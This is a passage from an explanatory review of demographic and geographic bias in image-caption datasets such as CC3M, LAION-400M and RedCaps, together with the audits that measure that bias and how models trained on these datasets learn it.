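| Emotion | 46.5% | 0.37 |
| Skin tone, six types | 27.1% | 0.24 |

The gender figures are a reliable record of how people look to others. The ethnicity figures are less reliable, since all three workers agreed on only about half of the people. Even that level of agreement may overstate how reliable the labels are. About 74 per cent of the 84 workers were from the United States and 86 per cent had lighter skin, and Garcia and colleagues suggest that similar backgrounds made the workers agree more often. Workers from several continents might have divided ethnicities differently. Nobody can reliably tell the six skin types apart in a photograph, partly because lighting changes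 how skin looks.

### CC3M compared with COCO

Garcia and colleagues compared CC3M with an earlier study's labels for COCO, the hand-captioned dataset.

| | CC3M | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 63.6% | 47.4% |
| Women | 35.1% | 23.7% |
| Men for every woman | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Lighter skin | 79.7% | 61% |
| Darker skin | 15.7% | 8.1% |
| People with lighter skin for every one with darker skin | 5.1 | 7.5 |

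COCO has fewer women for each man than CC3M, and fewer people with darker skin for each person with lighter skin. Researchers nevertheless concluded that CC3M, the scraped dataset, is more unbalanced, because they subtracted one group's share from the other's. The gap between men and women is 28.5 points in CC3M and 23.7 in COCO, and the skin tone gap is also wider in CC3M. But about 29 per cent of the people in the COCO study have neither gender label, and about 31 per cent have no skin tone label. Missing labels lower both groups' shares and so narrow the gap between them, a problem that ratios avoid.

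The comparison is not evidence that scraping produced a less balanced set of people than the more careful method did. But the ratios would be misleading if most of the people without labels belonged to one group, which is possible.

### Labelling 200 million people in LAION-400M

Girrbach and colleagues wanted to label all of LAION-400M, partly to trace bias in models back to the data. The dataset has far too many pictures for human workers to label, so they trained classifiers instead.

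The researchers had downloaded 375.7 million of the images in 2022. A detector drew a box around each person it found. The researchers then dropped boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because below that size automated gender labels no longer reliably matched human ones. This left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million images.

For gender, three vision-language models labelled 3 million of the boxes as male, female, mixed or unclear. The researchers trained a smaller, faster classifier on 100,000 of these boxes, almost all of them ones on which the three models agreed. The classifier matched the models' labels on 97 per cent of the boxes held back for testing, and matched the human labels for 95 per cent of people in PHASE.

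Race was harder, and the researchers started from the captions. For each of seven categories, they listed countries and terms, then selected a million people whose captions contained a word from the list. A person's box entered the training data only if all three models chose the category that the caption suggested. This happened for 33.5 per cent of the candidates for "Black" but only 2.7 per cent of those for "Latino". The classifier therefore learned from the people whose appearance best fit the models' categories. It was right 87 per cent of the time on test cases chosen in the same way, so it probably does worse on everyone else.

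The classifiers labelled about 42 per cent of the boxes in LAION-400M as men and 35 per cent as women. Without the mixed and unclear boxes, men make up 55 per cent, compared with 64 per cent in PHASE, which annotates people in CC3M. CC3M may have a higher share of men, but the difference could also arise because Garcia and colleagues left out small figures and drawings, which the LAION-400M count includes.

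About 28 per cent of the boxes were labelled White, roughly four times the share labelled Black, the next largest group. The classifier labelled more than half of the boxes as showing no clear sign of race. Boxes labelled White therefore make up at least 56 per cent of those given a race label.

Only 17 per cent of the images with people show both men and women. Alt-text normally describes the whole picture, so its words usually accompany one gender only, which gives a model many examples from which to link those words to that gender.

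### Crime words

To find out what kind of text accompanies each group, Girrbach and colleagues drew up a list of 63 words about crime, including "thug", "fraud", "arrest" and "terrorist". They collected the images whose captions contained these words and set aside any with mixed or unclear labels. They then compared each group's share of these images with its usual share:

$$\Delta_g = \frac{p_g^{\text{crime}} - p_g}{p_g}$$

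Here *p<sub>g</sub>* is group *g*'s share in the dataset and *p<sub>g</sub><sup>crime</sup>* is its share among images with crime words. Suppose men make up 53 per cent of the images that show only men or only women. The measured change for men is +0.57, so their share among images with crime words would be 53 × 1.57, or about 83 per cent. Women's share would fall from 47 to 17 per cent. Men's actual share in the dataset is between 50 and 55 per cent, because they are a majority of these images, but a smaller one than among the boxes.

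| Group | Change in share with crime words |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

A small group can have a large relative increase and still make up a small share of the images. If people labelled Middle Eastern were 3 per cent of all labelled images, an increase of 206 per cent would bring them to about 9 per cent of those with crime words in their captions. White people, starting from 55 per cent, would fall to about 43 per cent and still be the largest group. A picture of someone labelled Middle Eastern is about four times as likely to have a crime word in its caption as a picture of someone labelled White (3.06 divided by 0.78), and a picture of someone labelled Black is about twice as likely.

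When a caption contains a crime word, the person pictured may be a police officer making an arrest or a prosecutor rather than the accused. Several of the words also have innocent meanings. "Battery" is on the list as a form of assault, but most captions that contain it are probably about electrical batteries. Such captions add noise that would tend to bring all the groups closer to their usual shares, but it is harder to see how they could produce a threefold increase for one group.

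### The tone of the captions

Girrbach and colleagues also scored captions with VADER, a program that looks up each word's positive or negative rating in a list and combines the ratings into a score from −1 to 1. After they left out neutral captions, 33 per cent of captions for pictures of men were negative, compared with 21 per cent for pictures of women. The Middle Eastern group had the highest share of negative captions, at 40 per cent. It also had the lowest average score, at 0.03, compared with about 0.11 for White and Southeast Asian people.

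VADER scores reflect a caption's subject as much as its writer's feelings, so a negative score is not a sign of hostility. A caption about people fleeing a war gets a low score, however sympathetic its writer was.

The captions for women are more positive on average and also more often hateful. Girrbach and colleagues applied the hate-speech classifier that Birhane and colleagues had used on samples of LAION's captions, and captions with pictures of women got high scores more often. Many of the highest-scoring captions were pornographic. The classifier's developers trained it to detect hatred of women and immigrants in particular, so it may miss some abuse aimed at men.

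### Whether news coverage explains the crime words

Some of the association between the Middle Eastern group and crime probably comes from news photographs. Girrbach and colleagues note that pictures of people in this group often show armed conflict. They also had a model describe every person in the dataset and looked for topics unusually common for each group. For Middle Eastern men, these included Islam, weapons and the military. "Terrorist" is one of the 63 crime words, and many captions containing it must come from reports of attacks and wars.

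The topics most closely tied to Black men were mainly sports such as basketball and American football, although "assault" and "injury" also appeared. War reporting is therefore a poor explanation for the Black group's increase. Reports of arrests and trials might account for it, but the topics are not enough to confirm this.

The model-written descriptions provide another clue, because the model's prompt did not include the alt-text. Crime words appeared in only 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of these descriptions, but were about twice as common for people labelled Middle Eastern as for people labelled White. Pictures of people labelled Middle Eastern may contain more weapons, police or printed headlines. The model may also be biased, and Girrbach and colleagues acknowledge that the two explanations are difficult to separate.

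Girrbach and colleagues counted all websites together, but a researcher could use the image addresses to count news sites separately. If the increase for the Middle Eastern group disappeared outside the news, reporting would be the main cause.

Knowing whether these associations come from news photographs or from slurs would help fix the problem, since news photographs are easier to remove than scattered slurs. It would matter less for training, since a model can learn the same association from a war correspondent's captions as from a bigot's. News is also selective, so a photograph of a bombing reaches far more websites than one of the same street on an ordinary day.

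The researchers interpret the topics for White people, which include pregnancy, flowers, ageing and management, as a sign that White people are treated as the default in the dataset. Their ranking method contributes to this pattern because it ranks topics by how much more common a group is within a topic than in the whole dataset. A group that makes up 30 per cent of the dataset can be at most 3.3 times as common within a topic, while one at 1 per cent can be up to 100 times as common. A large group will therefore have milder and more general topics even if it isn't treated as the default.

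### LAION-5B and MONET

Two audits from 2026 cover later collections. In *Unmasking LAION-5B*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026) sampled about a million image addresses from the 2024 re-release of LAION-5B. They could download only 46 per cent of the images, in which they found 79,902 faces large enough to use. They then used two widely used programs, FairFace and DeepFace, to estimate each person's age, gender and race.

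The other audit covers MONET, the recaptioned collection that draws partly on CC12M. Aubin and colleagues used a Qwen model to examine about 5 million of the collection's images, instructing it to answer "unknown" when there was too little evidence.

| Audit | Men, out of those labelled as men or women | White people, out of those given a race |
|---|---|---|
| CC3M (PHASE) | 64% | About 63% |
| LAION-400M | 55% | At least 56% |
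| LAION-5B, FairFace | 57% to 61% | 50% to 60% |
| LAION-5B, DeepFace | Over 70% | 50% to 60% |
| MONET | About half | Not labelled |

In the audits of scraped data, men are a majority and White people are the largest group. Estimates of the male majority's size vary, even when two classifiers are applied to the same faces. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues calculate a sampling error of about half a percentage point, but the FairFace and DeepFace estimates differ by at least nine points, so the choice of classifier affects the result far more than a larger sample would.

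An even split is an obvious reference point for gender, but race has no equally obvious one. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues compare each group with an equal share of about 16 per cent, but six equal groups would not match the population of the world or any particular country. Their result shows that the dataset is lopsided, but a reader would have to choose a specific population to judge whether the dataset misrepresents it.

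In LAION-5B, women are more common than expected among younger people and less common than expected among older people. The change comes at about age 30 in FairFace's estimates and about 40 in DeepFace's, which are generally higher. An overall figure for women doesn't show this shortage of middle-aged and older women.

The researchers also ran a program that classifies facial expressions. To measure how strongly a group *g* goes with an expression *y*, they used a score called Ducher's Z. When the two occur together more often than chance predicts, it is

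$$Z = \frac{p_{gy} - p_g\,p_y}{\min(p_g,\,p_y) - p_g\,p_y}$$

where *p<sub>gy</sub>* is the share of faces that belong to the group and have the expression. The score is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if they overlap as much as they can. For men and anger it was 0.42. If 59 per cent of all faces are male, the middle of FairFace's range, a score of 0.42 means that about 76 per cent of the angry faces are male. The score for women and happiness was lower, at 0.19.

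The program classifies only 66 per cent of expressions correctly on its own test set. It was also trained on online photographs, in which earlier studies had found the same kinds of bias, so it may be more likely to label a man's face as angry. The finding about happiness is better supported, because PHASE's human workers also saw more happiness in women.

MONET differs from the others in gender and in skin tone. The Qwen model found about as many images of men as of women, and most skin tones fell in types 3 and 4, whereas PHASE's workers chose type 2 most often. MONET is not raw web data, and several things could explain the difference:

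- Aubin and colleagues removed small images from every source and visually unappealing ones from the largest, which may have favoured portraits and fashion over crowds and sport.
- About 13 per cent of MONET's images came from image generators.
- The model gave one gender label to each image, so a picture of eleven footballers counts once. PHASE and LAION-400M counted every person separately.
- The model reported the average skin tone of everyone in the picture, and averages tend towards the middle of a scale.

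The near-even split in MONET is weak evidence that filtering can balance a scraped dataset, because the labelling method may also have affected the split. Running the same method on MONET and on its unfiltered sources would separate the two effects.

### What the labels can and cannot establish

Perceived appearance is the right thing to measure for some purposes, because a model trained on the pictures has no access to anyone's identity either. But the results cannot show how many people of a given ethnicity or gender are in a dataset. The gender labels allow only for men and women, so the counts do not show non-binary people. Girrbach and colleagues acknowledge this, and point out that photographs rarely reveal a non-binary identity and that current models almost never assign that label.

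For race, even the standard for judging the programs is uncertain. Two people labelled 648 of the LAION-400M boxes, with a kappa of 0.654 between them. If the eight possible labels were equally common, they would agree by chance on 12.5 per cent of the boxes, and this kappa would mean that they actually agreed on about 70 per cent. The classifier's average kappa against the two people was almost as high, at 0.638. A better classifier could hardly score higher, because there is no settled answer for the boxes that the two people labelled differently.

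People and the classifier often disagreed about who was White, Latino or Middle Eastern, and about who was East Asian or Southeast Asian. FairFace and DeepFace also confuse these groups. FairFace labeled more faces in LAION-5B as Middle Eastern and fewer as Asian than DeepFace did.

Classifier errors matter most for small groups. Suppose that 2 per cent of the boxes show people who look Middle Eastern, and that the classifier recognises 92 per cent of them, as it did in testing. It would then correctly label 1.84 per cent of all boxes as Middle Eastern. If White people make up 28 per cent of the boxes and the classifier mistakes 2 per cent of them for Middle Eastern, it would wrongly add another 0.56 per cent of all boxes to the group. Nearly a quarter of the boxes labelled "Middle Eastern" would then show White people.

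Random labeling errors would blur the differences between groups and make the measured association with crime words weaker than the real one, but errors that depend on the scene could exaggerate it. Girrbach and colleagues inspected errors in the gender labels and found that the classifier sometimes relied on clothing when the person was mostly hidden. The race classifier learned its Middle Eastern category from pictures with captions naming countries such as Iraq, Syria and Yemen, and those pictures probably include many soldiers and fighters. If it learned to treat combat dress as a sign of being Middle Eastern, it would put more people from war photographs into that group, and their captions are more likely to mention crime. Classifying only the faces would be one way to test this.

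The boxes labelled "unclear", which make up more than half of the total for race, are another source of doubt because they are not a random sample. On test images, the classifier labelled White people "unclear" more often than it did other groups, so Girrbach and colleagues think that the true White share is even higher. But the classifier's scores for "Black" and "unclear" rose and fell together across the dataset, which may mean that it undercounts Black people as well.

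The main imbalances hold despite these problems. The findings about gender are the most reliable, because the classifier and the human checkers never mistook a man for a woman or the reverse in the 648 boxes. White people are the largest group by so much that no plausible error rate would change the order. The finding about the Middle Eastern group and crime words is large enough to hold even with a good deal of mislabelling, but the exact figure of 206 per cent is not very reliable.

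### RedCaps without faces

The same questions are harder to answer for RedCaps because Desai and colleagues tried to exclude all images of people. We could therefore infer little about Reddit from a low share of women or Black people among those who remain in the dataset.

Desai and colleagues acknowledge that some groups may still appear more often than others, and that certain objects may appear mostly with one gender. When they checked the remaining images, they recorded only whether a face was present, and the 79 faces they found are too few for a useful breakdown. If half were women, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points either way. A larger sample would also have to account for errors by the face detector. If it misses some groups' faces more often than others', those groups will be overrepresented among the faces that remain.

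An audit of RedCaps could count bodies instead of faces, but gender and race are much harder to judge from a hand or a back. FairFace and DeepFace would not work on such images because they analyze faces, and a classifier like Girrbach and colleagues' would have to rely on unreliable cues such as sleeves and nail varnish.

The titles still mention people, often ones who are not in the picture, as in "My mom tied this mouse". A model could learn from such mentions across 12 million titles to associate mothers with some crafts and fathers with others, even if no picture shows a mother or father. A researcher would have to compare the words for relatives and partners with the objects in the pictures to find this bias.

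## Which countries, languages and contributors the data come from

The released tables for CC12M and RedCaps have no column for the country a photograph shows. But captions often name a place, and Basu and colleagues used those names to estimate which countries appear in CC12M and two larger datasets, DataComp-1B (a filtered subset of CommonPool) and the English part of Re-LAION. The method would not work on CC3M, because Google deleted most place names from its captions. The evidence for RedCaps is less direct and comes from surveys of Reddit's users, the sizes of its communities and a list of common place names.

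### From a place name to a country

Basu and colleagues chose twenty everyday things that people photograph all over the world. Nine are buildings or rooms, such as houses, hotels and kitchens, and six are landscapes, such as beaches and hills. The rest are roads, cars, jewellery, wedding dresses and flags. For each thing, they took up to a million captions per dataset that contained the word.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, identified the main place named in each caption. A program then found the ten closest matches in GeoNames, a worldwide database of places, and Gemini chose a country using that list. Simple word matching would be unreliable for names like "Buffalo", which can be a city or an animal, and "Cambridge", which is a city in both Britain and the United States.

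A caption can mention a house when the picture shows only the people inside it. The researchers therefore trained classifiers on about 600 hand-labelled pictures for each thing, and dropped any image-caption pair whose picture didn't show the thing mentioned. The classifiers' F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 0.88 out of 1.

The country labels were tested on three sets of text. Recall is the share of named countries that the method found.

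| Test text | Number | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION captions, labelled by the researchers | 5,000 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| LAION captions with the place swapped for one from GeoNames | About 57,000 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Wikipedia sentences about ten countries with low GDP | 1,665 | 0.95 | 0.91 |

The first row is the best guide to performance on web captions. The second test was easier because its correct answers came from the same database that the method uses. The third test checks whether the method misses countries that rarely appear online. Recall on this test was almost the same as on LAION's captions, so missed names probably explain little of Africa's small share in the results, although the test used Wikipedia sentences, which are tidier than alt-text.

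### A few countries account for most captions

Across the three datasets, the United States, Britain and Canada account for 48.0 per cent of the captions with an identifiable country. All of Africa accounts for 3.8 per cent and South America for 1.8 per cent. The table breaks the results down by dataset and includes three of the other languages in Re-LAION.

| Continent | CC12M | DataComp-1B | Re-LAION, English | Re-LAION, Spanish | Re-LAION, Japanese | Re-LAION, Hindi |
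|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 36.9% | 33.6% | 42.8% | 18.0% | 14.7% | 2.8% |
| Europe | 28.6% | 39.2% | 30.8% | 40.9% | 10.3% | 3.0% |
| Asia | 22.0% | 17.4% | 16.7% | 11.0% | 70.4% | 92.6% |
| Oceania | 6.8% | 4.3% | 4.4% | 1.3% | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Africa | 3.9% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 2.3% | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| South America | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.6% | 26.4% | 1.4% | 0.2% |

Africa has about 18 per cent of the world's people, South America about 5 per cent and Asia nearly three-fifths. Asia's share of CC12M is larger than Africa's or South America's, but Asia is about as scarce in the dataset as South America relative to population.

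CC12M is slightly less geographically concentrated than the other two English datasets. Fifteen countries account for 70.8 per cent of its captions linked to a country, compared with 74.0 per cent in DataComp-1B and 77.2 per cent in Re-LAION. Within CC12M, the share ranges from 51.3 per cent for flags to 89.4 per cent for kitchens, so a model trained on it gets kitchens from a narrower range of countries than flags.

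Twelve of the top fifteen countries are the same in all three datasets. Google used its own crawlers for CC12M, while the other two datasets come from Common Crawl. The imbalance therefore probably reflects the English-language web more than how any one team collected pages.

### Large economies and varied pictures

The number of captions per country in CC12M has a correlation of 0.82 with GDP. Basu and colleagues conclude that wealthier countries appear more often, but total GDP also depends on population. In Re-LAION, the correlation is 0.84 with total GDP and only 0.22 with GDP per person, so a small, rich country doesn't necessarily appear often. The United States has both the largest economy and the most captions, and may account for much of the correlation by itself. Recalculating without it would show whether the pattern holds among other countries.

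For houses in Re-LAION, the correlation drops to 0.28. Europe accounts for 60.8 per cent of the house captions and North America for 22.0 per cent. British property listings are a likely reason, since one sample caption advertises a "4 bed detached house for sale in Southfields, Rochester".

For eight of the twenty things, the researchers also compared each country's share of Re-LAION's captions with an estimate of its share in the real world:

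$$r_c = \frac{p_c^{\text{dataset}}}{p_c^{\text{world}}}$$

A country counted as overrepresented if this ratio was at least 1.5 and as underrepresented if it was below 1/1.5 (about 0.67). On average, 32.4 per cent of countries were overrepresented and 33.8 per cent were underrepresented. The United States was consistently overrepresented, while Cambodia, Zimbabwe and Haiti were often underrepresented.

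Some of the real-world figures are crude substitutes. For jewellery, the researchers used exports, and by that measure 70.8 per cent of countries were overrepresented, probably because a few countries export most of the world's jewellery while people wear it everywhere.

Having more pictures from a country doesn't guarantee that they are more varied. To measure variety, Basu and colleagues used the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct images a set contains. They used CLIP to compare every pair of images in a set of *N*, put the similarities in a matrix, divided it by *N* and calculated its eigenvalues *λ<sub>i</sub>*:

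$$\text{Vendi score} = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right)$$

The variety score ranges from 1 for identical images to *N* for *N* completely different ones. Re-LAION's 715 pictures of Norwegian roads score 8.8, while its 274 pictures of Mexican roads score 14.0. The Norwegian pictures mostly show roads in scenic landscapes, and the Mexican ones include more people and cars. Across countries, the correlation between the number of pictures and their variety averages 0.54.

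### Captions that name no country

All these shares exclude captions with no identifiable country, which make up 58.0 per cent of the captions examined in CC12M. The proportion without an identifiable country is 15.7 per cent for islands, 27.6 per cent for hotels and 82.2 per cent for kitchens. Hotels have to tell guests where they are, but shops selling kitchen cupboards have no reason to say where they photographed them.

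Captions that name no country could shift the results in either direction. If people name a place mainly when it is far from their readers, ordinary American and British scenes would be more common among these captions, and the real imbalance would be larger than measured.

The missing captions are unlikely to conceal a balanced dataset, however. Suppose that Africa's true share of the CC12M pictures matched its 18 per cent of the world's population. The share of African scenes among the captions that name no country would then have to be

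$$\frac{18 - 0.42 \times 3.9}{0.58} \approx 28\%$$

or about seven times their share among the captions that do.

The instructions to Gemini may also have lowered the count for some regions. Basu and colleagues told it to return no country if a caption named only a continent or a broad region such as the Caribbean, so "a beach in Texas" would count but "a beach in Africa" would not. If English-speaking writers name only the continent more often for Africa than for Europe, the method underestimates Africa's share.

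The country a caption mentions may also differ from the one where the photograph was taken. "Wooden Framed HOME American Flag" counts towards the United States, although the seller could have photographed the flag anywhere. A tourist's snapshot counts towards the country the tourist visited, so the results describe the places captions mention, not the people who wrote them.

### The language of the captions

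Re-LAION's captions in other languages come from the same web archive as its English ones, so comparing them can show what difference language makes. Basu and colleagues machine-translated Spanish, Japanese, Greek and Hindi captions into English and applied the same method. South America's share is 26.4 per cent in Spanish and 1.6 per cent in English. Japanese and Hindi captions mostly name places in Asia. Greek captions are more mixed, with 47.4 per cent naming places in Europe.

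These differences are probably too large to be explained by translation errors. The Hindi result is the least certain, because only five of the twenty things had enough Hindi captions to study.

Adding Spanish captions to an English dataset would therefore raise South America's share considerably. If 14 per cent of the captions linked to a country were Spanish and the rest English, South America would make up about 5 per cent of them, close to its share of the world's population. None of the four languages would do the same for Africa, whose share ranges from 1.0 to 3.8 per cent across them. French, Arabic or Swahili captions might, but the researchers did not test them.

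Adding more English captions would probably change Africa's and South America's shares very little. DataComp-1B is roughly a hundred times the size of CC12M, but the two continents' shares are within 0.2 percentage points of those in CC12M.

RedCaps is limited to English too. All 350 of its communities use mainly English, and the cleaning program removes non-Latin characters. The choice of communities probably does more to limit the language than the cleaning, because the cleaning left very few captions empty. People in Brazil or Japan can still write English titles, but those who post only in Portuguese or Japanese would mostly use other communities.

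### Who uses Reddit

Desai and colleagues warn that Reddit's users differ from the general population, which probably affects the objects and places that appear in RedCaps. They cite a survey of Americans in which 69 per cent of Reddit users were men and 58 per cent were aged 18 to 29. They also report that 49 per cent of Reddit's desktop traffic comes from the United States, so the survey applies to only about half of the desktop audience. The traffic figure excludes phones.

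The survey figures are also old. The comparison figures for men and young people match those in *Seven-in-Ten Reddit Users Get News on the Site* by Barthel, Stocking and colleagues (2016) at Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. At the time, 4 per cent of American adults used Reddit. By 2021 the figure was 18 per cent, according to Pew's *Americans’ Social Media Use 2025*. About half of the pairs in RedCaps date from 2019 and 2020, when the site had far more users than at the time of the survey that Desai and colleagues cite.

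An undated chart, Pew Research Center's *Who uses YouTube, WhatsApp and Reddit*, probably shows the 2021 results, because it gives the same total of 18 per cent. In it, 23 per cent of men and 12 per cent of women say they use Reddit. If men are 49 per cent of adults, their share of Reddit's American users is

$$\frac{0.49 \times 23}{0.49 \times 23 + 0.51 \times 12} \approx 65\%$$

The same approach gives the other estimates in the last column below.

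| Group | Share of US adults, about 2016 | Share of US Reddit users, about 2016 | Share of US Reddit users, about 2021 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 49% | 69% | 65% |
| Aged 18 to 29 | 22% | 58% | 44% |
| College educated | 28% | 36% | 40% |

Reddit's users were still mostly male when people posted most of RedCaps, but they were probably much older than the 2016 figures suggest. The small change in the share of men could easily be due to chance. With 4 per cent of adults using Reddit, even a survey of 5,000 people would include only about 200 Reddit users, which gives a margin of error of more than 6 points.

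Desai and colleagues also describe Reddit's users as predominantly White, at 63 per cent, but this is the only survey figure they don't compare with American adults. In the later chart, 17 per cent of White adults, 17 per cent of Black adults and 14 per cent of Hispanic adults use Reddit. The White majority among its American users therefore mostly reflects the country's population, unlike the male majority.

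More recent figures show that Reddit has kept growing. In 2025, 26 per cent of American adults used it, including about four in ten college graduates but only 15 per cent of those with a high school education or less. Men were still more likely than women to use it. Pew Research Center advises caution in comparing these figures with its pre-2023 ones, which came from phone surveys.

None of these surveys shows who posted the pictures, because most users of a site like Reddit mainly read it. Barthel and colleagues found that a minority of users wrote a large share of the comments, and posting photographs may be just as concentrated. RedCaps lists the username behind each post, so a researcher could count how many pairs the most active posters supplied. The usernames would not reliably reveal anyone's gender, age or country.

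### Men's rooms and women's rooms

Two communities in RedCaps seem to show the effect of a mostly male user base. Members of r/malelivingspace, who share pictures of men's homes, supplied 17,100 pairs, while the equivalent community for women, r/femalelivingspace, supplied 947. Training data drawn from both therefore contain about 18 pictures labelled as a man's room for each one labelled as a woman's.

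Men outnumbered women among Reddit's American users by only about two to one, so the user base can't explain a ratio of 18 to one. The women's community may have started later or attracted less attention. Women may also have posted their rooms in communities with neutral names, such as r/cozyplaces, which supplied 44,900 pairs.

Other comparisons give different results. Seven communities for sewing, knitting, crochet and similar crafts, which probably have many women among their members, supplied about 287,000 pairs, while eleven for woodwork, metalwork and tools supplied about 187,000. Adding four gun and knife communities to the second group raises its total to about 370,000, making it the larger group. The two living-space communities are a clear example of an imbalance within one subject, but a poor guide to how much of RedCaps comes from men.

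### Common place names in RedCaps

Desai and colleagues point out that the most frequent proper nouns in RedCaps include cities such as Chicago and London, states such as California and Texas, and countries such as Japan, Germany and India. They take this as a sign of geographic diversity. But three of those seven places are in the United States, and none is in Africa or South America.

A list of common names also cannot show how evenly the captions are spread among countries. The Vendi score formula can measure this if each country's share of the captions replaces *λ<sub>i</sub>*. Suppose half of the captions that name a place name one in the United States, and fifty other countries have 1 per cent each. The score is then about 14, so the captions are only as diverse as if they were spread equally among 14 countries.

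A count of country names in RedCaps captions would miss many American pictures, because Americans often give a city or state instead of a country. The cleaned captions are also in lower case, which makes it harder to tell Turkey from the bird or China from porcelain. Basu and colleagues' method uses the rest of the caption to decide such cases, and could be run on the original titles.

The results would need separating by community, because place names probably come up most often in landscape and city communities such as r/earthporn and r/cityporn, where a photograph's location is part of its appeal. Pictures there could come from all over the world even if most of the kitchens, gardens and pets in RedCaps came from a few English-speaking countries, and nobody could tell that from titles such as "mlem!"

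## What models learn from these captions

The 2021 RedCaps and CC12M papers tested their datasets by training captioning models on them and comparing the results with CC3M. Those models were small and their scores are outdated, but the comparisons are still useful because the same kind of model was trained on each dataset, and the differences in what the models learned largely match the differences in the data.

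### Captions that sound human

Desai and colleagues collected 1,000 new images posted to their chosen subreddits in the first week of 2021. For each image, they showed three workers one caption from a model trained on RedCaps and one from a model trained on CC3M, told them that a person had written one of the two, and asked which. The majority chose the RedCaps model's caption for 633 images. For one picture, the CC3M model produced "person , the dog , at the office", probably because Google had replaced so many names in CC3M with "person". The RedCaps model produced "my dog is helping me work from home".

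The test favoured RedCaps because the images came from the same communities as its training data. It also measured whether a caption sounded human, not whether it was correct. Having learned from Reddit titles, the RedCaps model captioned another picture "my first time seeing snow", which no photograph could confirm. When workers compared the model's captions with the real Reddit titles, they still took the model's caption for the human one in 416 cases.

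The model copied each community's stock phrases, but only when they suited the picture. For example, when given a photograph of Saturn and the subreddit name r/food, it still produced "the clearest image of saturn".

### Pets, food and scenes

Desai and colleagues also used the models for zero-shot classification. They wrote one caption for each category, such as "a photo of a beagle", and chose the caption that the model gave the highest probability. To check whether dataset size explained the results, they trained another model on only the RedCaps posts from 2020, a set about the same size as CC3M.

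| What the model had to recognise | Categories | CC3M | RedCaps, 2020 only | All of RedCaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog breeds | 37 | 15.5% | 41.8% | 42.4% |
| Dishes (Food-101) | 101 | 10.9% | 54.6% | 53.8% |
| Flowers | 102 | 10.1% | 33.5% | 26.2% |
| Birds | 500 | 1.6% | 11.8% | 8.3% |
| Car models | 196 | 0.5% | 3.2% | 3.1% |
| Countries | 211 | 0.5% | 2.3% | 3.6% |
| Scenes | 397 | 33.3% | 23.9% | 26.8% |

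A model trained on a smaller part of RedCaps did about as well as one trained on the full dataset, so the advantage over CC3M comes from the contents of RedCaps rather than its size. RedCaps includes Reddit communities devoted to a single breed or dish, and the model was trained on the community names along with the captions. It could therefore learn the word "shiba" from a picture captioned only "mlem!", because the community name supplied the word.

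The CC3M model identified cars and countries no better than random guessing, which would be right about 0.5 per cent of the time. Google had removed brand and place names from the captions, so the model had almost no chance to learn them. It had still learned something about how cars look. When the researchers kept its image-processing part fixed and trained a simple classifier on labelled cars, accuracy rose to 25.2 per cent, compared with 43.9 per cent for the RedCaps model.

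CC3M did better on scenes, perhaps because a Reddit title is more likely to mention a cat than the room it is in. Adding the same kind of classifier to both models narrowed the gap to 70.0 against 67.3 per cent, so the RedCaps model seems to have had more trouble linking scenes to their names than telling them apart.

None of these scores was high, even for 2021. A version of CLIP scored 81.1 per cent on Food-101, though it had a different design, far more training and a dataset of 400 million pairs.

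### CC12M and unfamiliar objects

To evaluate CC12M, Changpinyo and colleagues trained captioning models on either CC3M or CC12M, then fine-tuned (trained further) some of them on the smaller COCO dataset. They tested the models on nocaps, a set of pictures containing many objects that COCO's captions don't cover. The scores below are CIDEr scores, which measure how closely a model's caption resembles several captions written by people.

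| First training data | Fine-tuned on COCO | Score on unfamiliar objects | Score on all pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Trained on COCO only | 34.1 | 54.7 |
| CC3M | No | 37.3 | 29.7 |
| CC12M | No | 41.6 | 27.1 |
| CC3M | Yes | 65.3 | 73.2 |
| CC12M | Yes | 91.3 | 87.4 |

CC12M helped most with unfamiliar objects because it contains more of their names. "Sumo" occurs once in CC3M and 661 times in CC12M. Models trained on more data could name sumo wrestlers, while others mentioned only men or people. A model trained without the word "bagpipes" called them a "microphone".

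Without fine-tuning, the CC12M model scored slightly lower overall than the CC3M model because its captions resembled alt-text, and CIDEr penalises wording that differs from the reference captions. Brief training on COCO corrected the style while keeping the vocabulary. The best CC12M score was slightly above the 87.1 that human captions received, but this is also due to CIDEr's dependence on style and does not mean that the model described pictures better than people.

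CC12M has nearly four times as many pairs, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of its looser filters from that of its size. A test on a random quarter of CC12M would have separated the two.

### Measuring how gender bias passes from data to models

Models also learn which people tend to appear with which words. Girrbach and colleagues used their gender labels for LAION-400M to measure how closely a model's associations follow the data. They took social categories, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner", from two lists and kept those that occurred at least 100 times in the dataset, which left 2,261 from the main list and 356 from the other.

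For each category, the researchers found every caption containing its name and kept the pairs whose image showed only women or only men. They measured bias in the data as the share of these pairs that showed women.

They then took a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M and compared the category's name with a set *F* of pictures of women and a set *M* of pictures of men. The model's bias for category *c* was

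$$d(c) = \frac{s_F(c) - s_M(c)}{\sigma(c)}$$

Here *s<sub>F</sub>*(*c*) and *s<sub>M</sub>*(*c*) are the word's average cosine similarities to the pictures of women and the pictures of men, and *σ*(*c*) is the standard deviation of its similarities to all the pictures. Dividing by *σ*(*c*) puts all categories on the same scale. A positive score means the model associates the word more with women.

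Finally, they drew the straight line that best predicts *d* from the share of women in the data. Suppose there were only three occupations, with these invented figures:

| Occupation | Women's share in the data | Model's score *d* | Score predicted by the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter | 20% | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| Librarian | 50% | +0.6 | +0.2 |
| Nurse | 80% | +0.6 | +0.8 |

The score for "nurse" could come from an average similarity of 0.245 to the women's pictures and 0.230 to the men's, with a standard deviation of 0.025. The best line rises by 0.2 for every 10 percentage points. The quality of the fit, *R*², compares the line's errors with the spread of the scores around their average of 0.2:

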